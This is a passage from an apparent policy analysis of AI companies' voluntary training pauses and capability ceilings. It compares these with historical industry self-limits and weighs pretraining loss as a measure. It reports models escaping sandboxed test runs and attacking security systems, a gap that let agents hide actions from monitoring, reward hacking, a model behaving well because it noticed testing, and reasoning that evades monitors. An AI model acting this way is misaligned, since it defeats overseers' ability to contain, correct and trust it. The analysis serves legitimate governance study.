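The pauses were less complete than the table suggests. Smaller training runs and other research continued during the first pause, and some Astra training continued where it met the new security requirements. Neither pause affected ChatGPT or the service OpenAI sells to software developers. But some work stopped for longer than the headlines suggested. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said in August that it was "very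 far from everything running back to normal". A few small experimental runs were still on hold in September.

OpenAI has never said how much the pauses cost. It wrote in August that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that the extra monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate leaves out the cost of the pause itself, and even $15 million is less than three hours of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. The lost time was worth far more, since OpenAI's closest rivals were still training. OpenAI also abandoned the run in which the September escape happened and planned to start a new one, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

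OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had some evidence for this. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems, its previous model tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59%, though roughly one in twelve still got through.

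The September escape came less than five weeks after OpenAI had announced its new protections. Its monitoring worked well, raising an alert within 15 minutes and notifying a human reviewer three minutes later, but its barriers against internet access had a gap. Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, then fixed the flaws they found. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the patches.

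Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit uses its power to delay models. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The public learned of these requests only because he had to testify, so there may be others that remain undisclosed.

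Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Yet it had found three escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security test runs. 千龙网 reports that it paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. It didn't delay a pretraining run until November.

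### Holding back a finished model

Companies have delayed releasing models more often than training them. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. In OpenAI's 2026 principles, Altman calls that fear "a misplaced worry" but credits it with leading the company to release its models in stages.

Anthropic had trained the first Claude by spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research because it didn't want to speed up the AI race. This is probably the most expensive restraint any AI company has shown, since Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. The restraint ended once a rival had released a comparable product. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, and *Core Views on AI Safety* explained that the gap between Claude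 and publicly available models had become smaller.

The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview followed a similar course but was much shorter. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic was holding back something its competitors didn't yet have. About two months after the restriction began, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

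This time Anthropic released the model without waiting for rivals to catch up. It did so once it had safeguards it considered good enough, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. It initially limited the model's strongest hacking tools to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Both companies could start earning money from most of their model's abilities while restricting the most dangerous ones.

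### Which promises lasted

The promises that companies kept mostly had a specific trigger and a way to resume work. OpenAI slowed down when a test suggested that Astra might be Critical, and Anthropic added protections when it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help with weapons. Each company could see what it had to do before continuing and expected to do so within weeks. The promises that failed could have held the companies back indefinitely. OpenAI's Charter clause could have required it to stop competing, and Anthropic's original pause would have lasted until its safeguards were ready, however long that took.

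Cost only partly explains which promises companies have kept. Anthropic lost its federal business rather than drop two restrictions, while OpenAI reportedly didn't give its Superalignment safety team computing power it could have afforded. Visibility may help explain the difference. The Pentagon dispute was front-page news, and Anthropic's staff and customers would have noticed at once if it had given in, whereas only insiders knew how many chips the Superalignment team received.

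Google withdrew its pledge and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, even though both commitments were public. Publicity only meant that the companies had to withdraw them openly. In both cases, executives cited competition as a reason and changed the policy before anyone could catch the company breaking it. A rival relying on a public promise should therefore worry more about a revision than a secret breach, at least while breaches are easy to detect.

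No frontier developer has publicly given up a level of capability that it believed it could reach. OpenAI came closest when it held back its largest reinforcement learning run for at most about five weeks. Anthropic's current delay to pretraining will be longer if it lasts until January, but the company still intends to train the model. A developer might have abandoned a dangerous line of research without telling anyone, but every announced halt has been a delay of weeks, and no company has yet had to maintain one while a rival overtook it.

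## Self-imposed product limits in other industries

Companies in other industries have had to keep a self-imposed limit while a rival surpassed them. BMW had capped the speed of its cars and Porsche hadn't, so a cheaper Porsche could overtake an expensive BMW on the autobahn. A speed cap closely resembles a capability ceiling, since it restricts how well the product may perform. Other industries have limited what they advertise, whom they sell to or which experiments they run.

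Whether a self-imposed product limit lasts depends on who could see a breach, what a company would gain from one, and what outside threat made the companies accept the limit.

### Caps on speed and power

BMW started the German limit in 1987, when it electronically limited its 12-cylinder 750i to 250 km/h. According to European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters*, BMW hoped to head off a legal speed limit on the autobahn, which some politicians were pressing for. Other carmakers, including Mercedes and Audi, adopted the same cap. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* traces the agreement to a Green Party campaign in the 1970s, but the Greens only became a national party in 1980, so 1987 is more plausible.

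Anyone could detect a breach by timing a car on an empty stretch of autobahn. The gain from a breach was modest because few people bought such fast cars, although the profit on each was high. If a breach had led to a legal speed limit, every German carmaker would have lost a selling point.

Carmakers began to relax the cap in the mid-2000s. Porsche's six-cylinder Boxster could reach 256 km/h, and one German executive called it "ridiculous" that such a car could pass a more powerful one. Mercedes let buyers of its fastest models request a top speed of 280 or 300 km/h, and BMW was preparing models that could reach 320. Audi sold a few cars limited to 280 km/h as a test, without public discussion. Lexus also wanted to drop its cap but was waiting for Audi to go first.

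Nobody announced the end of the 250 km/h agreement, and ordinary Mercedes and BMW models kept to the limit. BMW's fastest cars came from a subsidiary, M GmbH, and a BMW board member stressed that this was a separate company. An AI developer could use the same excuse if its promise didn't cover subsidiaries and partners.

The cap did at least help the carmakers politically. Germany still had no general speed limit in 2020, although Fortune (2020) reports that slightly more than half of Germans wanted one of 130 km/h. A car capped at 250 km/h can still go nearly twice that fast, so the carmakers gave up very little safety-relevant speed in return for avoiding a legal limit. A very high capability ceiling could help AI companies in the same way, by making a law look unnecessary while hardly restraining anyone.

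Japan's carmakers call such arrangements *jishu-kisei*, or "mutual self-restraint", according to The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008). In the mid-1970s, when the police and government were worried about street gangs speeding in cars and on motorcycles, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers' Association suggested that its members limit new cars to 180 km/h. The carmakers later agreed informally that no car would have more than 280 PS (metric horsepower), or about 276 hp. Engineering Community's *15 Years at 276 HP* dates this limit to 1989. Road deaths in Japan had passed 10,000 the year before.

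The carmakers kept this agreement mostly in their published figures. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* says Nissan's Skyline GT-R really made closer to 320 hp, roughly 15% above the limit. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* cites a limited-edition Subaru with 296 hp and calls the agreement "comical at best". Checking an engine's power takes a dynamometer, a machine that measures the force at the wheels. Enthusiasts ran these tests, so a carmaker could win their admiration for a powerful engine and still print 280 in the brochure. AI developers could evade a ceiling in the same way if it relied on scores they publish themselves.

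By the early 2000s, European and American carmakers, who had never joined the agreement, were selling more powerful cars. In July 2004, JAMA called for an end to the limit after finding no link between engine power and road deaths. On 7 October, Honda (2004) announced a new Legend saloon with 300 horsepower, and other companies soon followed. By then, JAMA had already given up on the agreement that Honda is often blamed for breaking. However, a new car takes years to design, so Honda had almost certainly been preparing to exceed the limit while it was in force.

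The older 180 km/h limit lasted longer. Nissan's 2007 GT-R still had it in Japan, and the driver could lift it only when GPS showed that the car was at a racetrack. Japanese drivers had little use for speeds above 180 km/h, since the highest legal limit was then 100 km/h. Extra power was useful at any speed and helped Japanese cars compete with foreign ones.

Around 2000, the big motorcycle makers seem to have settled on a cap of 300 km/h, or 186 mph. Suzuki's Hayabusa had exceeded that in 1999, and the industry feared that European governments would intervene. The companies may never have made a formal agreement, and SlashGear's *The Unspoken Rule* doubts that they did. In 2007, the Italian company MV Agusta released a motorcycle with a top speed of 312 km/h and put the number in its name. SlashGear also found two BMW models listed at 188 and 189 mph, and videos in which the display on one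 of them shows 310 km/h. Speedometers usually read high, so the videos are weaker evidence than the listed speeds.

Several manufacturers now leave top speed out of their specifications, which makes it harder to tell who is keeping to the cap. But MV Agusta's motorcycle didn't start a race to 350 km/h, and the speeds BMW listed were within 5 km/h of the cap. Exceeding the cap by a few kilometres per hour gave MV Agusta some publicity but no lasting advantage, so its rivals had little reason to respond.

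In 2020, Volvo, acting alone, adopted a much stricter limit. It capped every new car at 180 km/h and said it would do so "even if this means losing potential customers". Some customers threatened to cancel their orders, according to Motor1's *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter*, and a German tuning firm set about removing the limiter. Volvo sold 705,452 cars in 2019 and about 763,000 in 2024. Many other things affect car sales, but the cap can't have been disastrous for them.

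Volvo's speed cap is the car case most like an AI company stopping alone, and it went well because most Volvo buyers care more about safety than about driving at 200 km/h. Those who wanted more speed could buy a Polestar 2, which reached 205 km/h, from an electric car brand that Volvo half owned. An AI company's customers use its model's full capability far more often than Volvo drivers use their cars' top speed.

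### Limits on advertising and selling

American distillers kept their advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and they feared that Congress would restrict alcohol again. No distiller could break this promise in secret, because advertisements only work if people notice them.

For decades, until the early 1980s, the broadcasters' own code also ruled out advertisements for spirits, so a distiller that wanted to break the ban would have struggled to find a station. The distillers kept their ban for more than ten years after the code lapsed, but keeping it became more expensive as Americans drank less liquor and brewers and winemakers, who had never accepted the ban, advertised on television.

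In June 1996, Seagram, one of the largest distillers, ran a commercial for its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. That November, the distillers' trade association dropped its voluntary ban on television advertising. President Clinton objected, and members of Congress proposed new restrictions but didn't pass them. The main national networks still refused the advertisements. NBC agreed to run them in December 2001 but reversed its decision three months later after heavy criticism. The networks' refusal, which the distillers didn't control, therefore outlasted the distillers' own promise.

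Within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies limited their sales of facial recognition. IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon banned police from using its Rekognition software for a year and extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

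The three companies gave up little, since Microsoft said it wasn't selling to police departments anyway and Amazon had only a few known police customers. The police could still buy facial recognition from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI. This fits the replacement argument, though the three companies may have helped the campaign for legal limits by agreeing that the technology was dangerous.

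Outsiders can sometimes discover a breach through public contracts, but a promise's wording leaves room for dispute. In 2023, The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics system for the British government that included facial recognition. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose software or intended for mass surveillance. In 2024, a US government inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon answered that its ban covered only police comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that the software had many other uses. Both answers may be correct, but most people who read the 2020 headlines would probably have expected the promises to cover more.

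The soy moratorium is a better model for a joint limit. In 2006, under pressure from environmental groups and international buyers, Brazil's main soy traders agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports that the agreement came to cover land cleared after July 2008. The moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets Amazon farmers clear 20% of their land.

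Satellites made the agreement enforceable. The traders and environmental groups could compare images of cleared forest with maps of soy fields to identify which farms to avoid. A trader that cheated could buy somewhat more soy but might lose its European customers. In 2015, Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Science* that in the two years before the agreement, nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon had come from cleared forest. By 2014, the share was about 1%. Deforestation may not have fallen by as much, because farmers could still clear forest for cattle. Sá Pessoa cites a July 2026 study that found 35% less deforestation in at-risk areas over the first decade, with no loss of productivity.

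The agreement lasted almost 20 years, until the major traders withdrew in January 2026. Nobody had secretly cheated, but farmers resented a private rule that stopped them from doing something legal, and the biggest soy-growing states passed laws that took tax benefits away from participating companies. The traders also faced a competition-law investigation for acting together (Chandrasekhar, 2026, *Sustainable soy*).

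In August, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the agreement was lawful but that states could still penalise companies for keeping it (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil's Supreme Court Upholds State Laws That Penalize the Soy Moratorium*). The court also ended the competition cases (O Tempo, 2026, *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça*). This decision came seven months too late to keep the traders together. Farmers in Mato Grosso, one of the main soy states, have promised to fight any attempt to recreate the agreement.

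This case is probably the most worrying one for AI developers. The traders had good monitoring and a limit that demonstrably worked, but their lawful agreement still collapsed because governments wanted the product it prohibited and made compliance expensive. Several American officials already believe any slowdown of AI would help China. They could break a joint ceiling without banning it, by giving government contracts to companies that stayed out.

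### The pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. They worried about experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the dangers or worked out how to contain them.

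About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, but that a few kinds of experiment would stay off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into rules for recipients of its grants.

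Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, which was short and had an obvious way to end. The scientists keeping it feared the experiments themselves, whereas the carmakers mainly feared legislators. Cheating also had little point, because scientists gain by being first to publish a result, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach.

Compliance weakened once the potential rewards grew. By 1977, several groups were racing to put the gene for insulin into bacteria, which promised scientific fame and a valuable drug. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. When they realised the problem, they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public found out months later from a report in *Science*. The risk seems to have been tiny, but the breach occurred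 in the most competitive part of the field, and outsiders didn't notice it.

Governments and funders also had power over these scientists. A university laboratory that ignored the NIH could lose its grants. The largest AI developers get their money from investors and customers, who would mostly welcome the next experiment.

### How voluntary limits perform on average

Looking at a whole industry is a better way to judge how often voluntary limits work, because well-known cases can't show this. The best-studied example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

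Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to work on reducing pollution but didn't say by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and outside verification wasn't required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time researchers studied the program, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

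King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. For each facility, they added up the emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with that expected for a facility of its size in its part of the industry. They then tested whether the programme's members improved faster than other firms.

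Members of the programme did not improve faster than non-members, and in some of King and Lenox's calculations they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between individual firms or facilities, so the safer conclusion is that the programme didn't help its members to improve faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have credited the programme with a large fall in pollution.

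Dirtier companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership can hide bad companies by making them look like good ones. AI pledges that any developer can sign carry the same risk. A careless company may gain more from signing than a careful one, which already has a good reputation.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, when pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. They tried to account for the fact that firms chose whether to join, partly by predicting membership from whether a firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed.

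In 2005, the association introduced mandatory certification by independent auditors. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on his research, takes a more favourable view of the reformed programme. King and his colleagues found that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. However, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that certification made no statistically significant difference to how fast members' emissions fell compared with those of other plants. Audits may improve a company's procedures without changing its results much, particularly if the company has not promised a specific result.

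King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation reduced the competition between them. The institute could also turn to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

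Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, and an accident at one could damage all the others. But the leading AI companies compete fiercely, and no American regulator can yet order one to stop a training run just because an industry body reports that the run is dangerous.

*Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a much broader review by the British bird conservation charity RSPB, covers 161 voluntary schemes from many sectors and countries. It scores each scheme on how ambitious its targets were, whether it met them, and how many companies took part. It found that 82% did poorly on at least one of these measures. Among schemes with enough information on targets, 64% missed most of them.

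A credible threat of regulation seemed to help. Of the schemes backed by such a threat, or working alongside regulations or financial incentives, 34% scored medium or high on everything the RSPB could assess, compared with 8% of all other schemes. The RSPB is a conservation charity, so it has an interest in finding that regulation matters, and it could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three measures. For most of the schemes, it also couldn't tell whether they had caused any of the changes. However, *Where is the evidence supporting voluntary and public private partnership policies*, a review of food policy, similarly found that most regulation worked, while voluntary approaches had mixed effects.

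The RSPB advises against voluntary schemes when they need nearly every company to take part in order to work, or when the risks are irreversible or poorly understood. Superintelligence meets all of these conditions, if the people who worry about it are right.

### What the lasting limits had in common

The table compares the limits on products, sales and research. Responsible Care isn't included because it had no specific limit to break.

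| Limit | Who could see a breach | What a breach would gain | Outside threat | How long it held, and why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cars: 250 km/h | Any owner or car magazine | A few very profitable sales | A speed limit on the autobahn | 1987 to the mid-2000s, and partly since; Porsche stayed out and customers wanted more speed |
| Japanese cars: 280 PS | Anyone with a dynamometer | Prestige and some sales | Official concern about road deaths | About 1989 to 2004, often only on paper; foreign rivals were more powerful |
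| Motorcycles: 300 km/h | Any owner or magazine | Publicity | European restrictions | From about 2000; small breaches since 2007 |
| Volvo cars: 180 km/h | Any owner | Customers who want speed | None in particular | Began in 2020; Volvo acted alone |
| American liquor: no broadcast advertising | Any viewer or listener | Sales lost to beer and wine | New laws on alcohol | 60 years on radio and 48 on television; Seagram broke it in 1996 |
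| Recombinant DNA: no experiments of certain kinds | Colleagues, and readers of any resulting paper | Being first with a discovery | Legislation and public alarm | July 1974 to February 1975; safety rules replaced it |
| Facial recognition: no sales to American police | Anyone who found the contract | A few contracts | Protests and legal bans | Began in 2020; narrow wording allowed related work |
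| Amazon soy: none from newly cleared land | Anyone with satellite images and crop maps | More soy to sell | Boycotts by buyers | 2006 to January 2026; states penalised companies that took part |

The distillers' ban held for decades and the soy moratorium for almost 20 years, and outsiders helped enforce both. Broadcasters turned down liquor advertisements, and foreign buyers didn't want the soy covered by the moratorium. The broadcasters lost revenue by refusing, but they risked heavy criticism if they accepted, as NBC discovered. The companies that made the promises controlled neither the broadcasters nor the buyers, which should help a promise last, according to the theory of credible commitment.

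In most of these cases, a company also had to reveal a breach to profit from it. Seagram had to show its commercial, and MV Agusta wanted everyone to know how fast its motorcycle was. The Japanese power limit is a partial exception, because carmakers could rely on rumours among enthusiasts. It was also the limit they exceeded most freely while claiming to respect it.

Competitors who had never agreed to the limits did much to undermine them. Porsche put pressure on BMW, and foreign carmakers put pressure on the Japanese. Distillers lost customers to brewers and winemakers, who didn't even sell the same product. Each limit cost more over time, and the companies that had kept it eventually asked why they should be the only ones.

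Once a big company openly abandoned a limit, the others could follow quickly. The distillers dropped their ban five months after Seagram's commercial. But the motorcycle makers' limit survived a small breach. An agreement can survive minor cheating if the cheater gains little from it.

These cases probably make voluntary limits look more durable than they are. A limit that companies dropped after six weeks might have left no press release, lawsuit or magazine article. Even limits that lasted for years left poor records. Much of what people know about the car and motorcycle agreements comes from enthusiasts, who disagree about when the agreements began and sometimes about whether they existed. The RSPB's sample has a similar problem, since it includes only schemes that somebody had assessed. Some successes must be missing too, but probably fewer, because companies usually like to advertise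 them.

### How well the comparison fits AI

A car's top speed is a single number that any buyer can measure, and it stays the same after the car leaves the factory unless somebody changes the electronics. AI capability has no such number, and a model can become more capable after training when its developer gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem.

It matters even more that an AI developer could profit from a breach while keeping it secret. A carmaker earns nothing from a 320 km/h car it doesn't sell, but an AI developer could use a forbidden model internally to design better models, find new drugs or trade on financial markets. It could profit for months before releasing anything that a customer could test. Of the historical cases, only the soy moratorium had a monitoring system that could detect breaches companies wanted to hide, and deforestation is much easier to detect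 than a training run.

Carmakers also had far less to gain from exceeding their limits. None expected to take over the whole market by selling a car that went 20 km/h faster, and building the 300-horsepower Legend didn't help Honda build a 600-horsepower car before anybody could respond. Carmakers could therefore wait to see what their competitors did. In the two-company game, this corresponds to a small payoff from crossing the limit and almost no chance of a permanent lead, the reverse of what an AI company may expect from superintelligence.

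If the leaders of AI companies believe that uncontrolled superintelligence could kill them, even if a rival builds it, they have a reason for restraint that the carmakers and distillers lacked. In that respect they are more like the scientists who stopped their own experiments in 1974. Those scientists kept their promise without fines or inspectors, but they had to keep it for only seven months, and nobody had yet built a business on the experiments.

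## Where to set the ceiling and how to measure it

In his November essay, Pachocki tries to give AI developers a number they can use to set a limit, as carmakers did with top speed. He wants a ceiling based on how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements he doesn't name. Stanciuc points out that Pachocki also doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

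### How loss works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 chose from about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 from about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At each step, the model gives every token a probability of coming next. To test a model, researchers take text it has never seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

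loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and

perplexity = exp(loss).

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 50% the first time and 25% the second. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8, so its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Loss also shows how far a model could compress the text. Without information about which tokens are common, storing each one takes about 16 bits. A model with a loss of 0.99 could reduce this to about 1.4 bits (0.99/ln 2). Understanding what a program does helps a model predict its next line that well, which is why Pachocki treats better compression as the source of a model's intelligence.

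His essay gives these approximate scores for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| The model that began to produce major results on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

OpenAI may reach that last range soon. It measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

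This range is the obvious candidate for the first limit because Pachocki also expects current methods for checking a model's alignment to work less well there, though he doesn't propose the limit himself. A ceiling of 0.70 would start to restrain OpenAI within months, so accepting one now would be much better evidence of sincerity than a promise to stop at some distant level.

### Why Pachocki prefers loss

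机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news site, sets out his reasons. Loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and models don't max it out as they do ordinary tests. A falling loss can be a sign of new abilities before anyone has written a test for them. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage when a model may start to behave dangerously.

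Earlier research gives him some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, and some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level. But the models were all of the same type and used the same data source and tokenizer, none of which rival companies share.

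No one can predict which capabilities will appear at which loss, either. When OpenAI published its graph, Yudkowsky wrote, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where the capabilities would fall on it. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the next ones will be. A developer can therefore use loss to predict that new capabilities will appear, but not whether they will be dangerous.

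### Comparing one company's loss with another's

The formula averages over tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, or about four English letters. Its loss per byte is 0.90/4 = 0.225. Model B has a loss of 0.75 per token, but its tokens average only 3 bytes, so its loss per byte is 0.25. Model B therefore predicts the text worse, even though its loss per token is lower.

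Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, matter for any deal between OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which would make its models look much closer to a fixed limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this wasn't hard. The arithmetic is easy, but OpenAI may have the same problem in its own series. It changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this.

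Another problem is that the companies measure loss on different test data. Anthropic's published losses fall from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

The companies could fix this by measuring loss per byte on the same new text. The choice of text may not matter much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 open-weight models on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other material, and the three sets of scores correlated strongly. The correlation also partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that OpenAI's graph exaggerates recent progress because newer models train on more code.

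Until the companies agree on a text, each could promise not to cut its own loss by more than a certain percentage, since percentages don't depend on the units used. OpenAI's November model has a loss 3.8% lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, and Anthropic's has a loss 5.1% lower than Fable 5.2's. But a 5% fall on one company's code may not mean the same as a 5% fall on another's, and such a promise would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead in December 2026.

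### What Kaplan thinks is wrong with a loss limit

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

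| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to let the loss fall below 0.90, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have built the more capable o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores GPT-4.5 at 137.2 (likely range 131 to 139) and o3 at 146.8 (144 to 149). The ranges don't overlap, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference.

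These four models are not an isolated case. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the company's score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 26 points. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in those years. Such a limit would constrain progress more today, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

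Ivanov estimated how much a loss limit might slow progress. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 capability points a year. Among open-weight models with the same loss, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of that rate. At these rates, a 20-point gain would take nearly three years under a loss limit instead of a year and a half. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models, and calls it the largest slowdown a limit could achieve, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

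Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without customers noticing, because they never use the raw pretrained model. For example, it could change how it finishes pretraining, or train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other way. Faking a low score on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to either sell a worse product or lie about the one it has.

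Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other measures, though he agrees that a company determined to sabotage its own score could easily do so. A loss limit might therefore work among companies that want it to work, but it would be a poor way to restrain a company trying to evade it.

### Which stage of training is riskier

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers into heavier reinforcement learning. This may be the hardest objection to settle, because the two companies disagree about where the danger comes from.

 

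Kaplan expects that developers would start from smaller pretrained models and train them much harder. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. More intense training makes this problem worse. Some recent incidents involved environments with this kind of mistake.

Kaplan also offers some evidence that better pretraining makes models safer. Anthropic ran an automated check for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better, on four models that went through later training at about the same time. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because of the test.

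OpenAI has the opposite worry. As loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan concedes this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He replies that the monitoring models will improve too. They may, but nobody has shown that they will improve fast enough. Both companies may be right about the danger they emphasise, and if so, a ceiling has to cover both stages.

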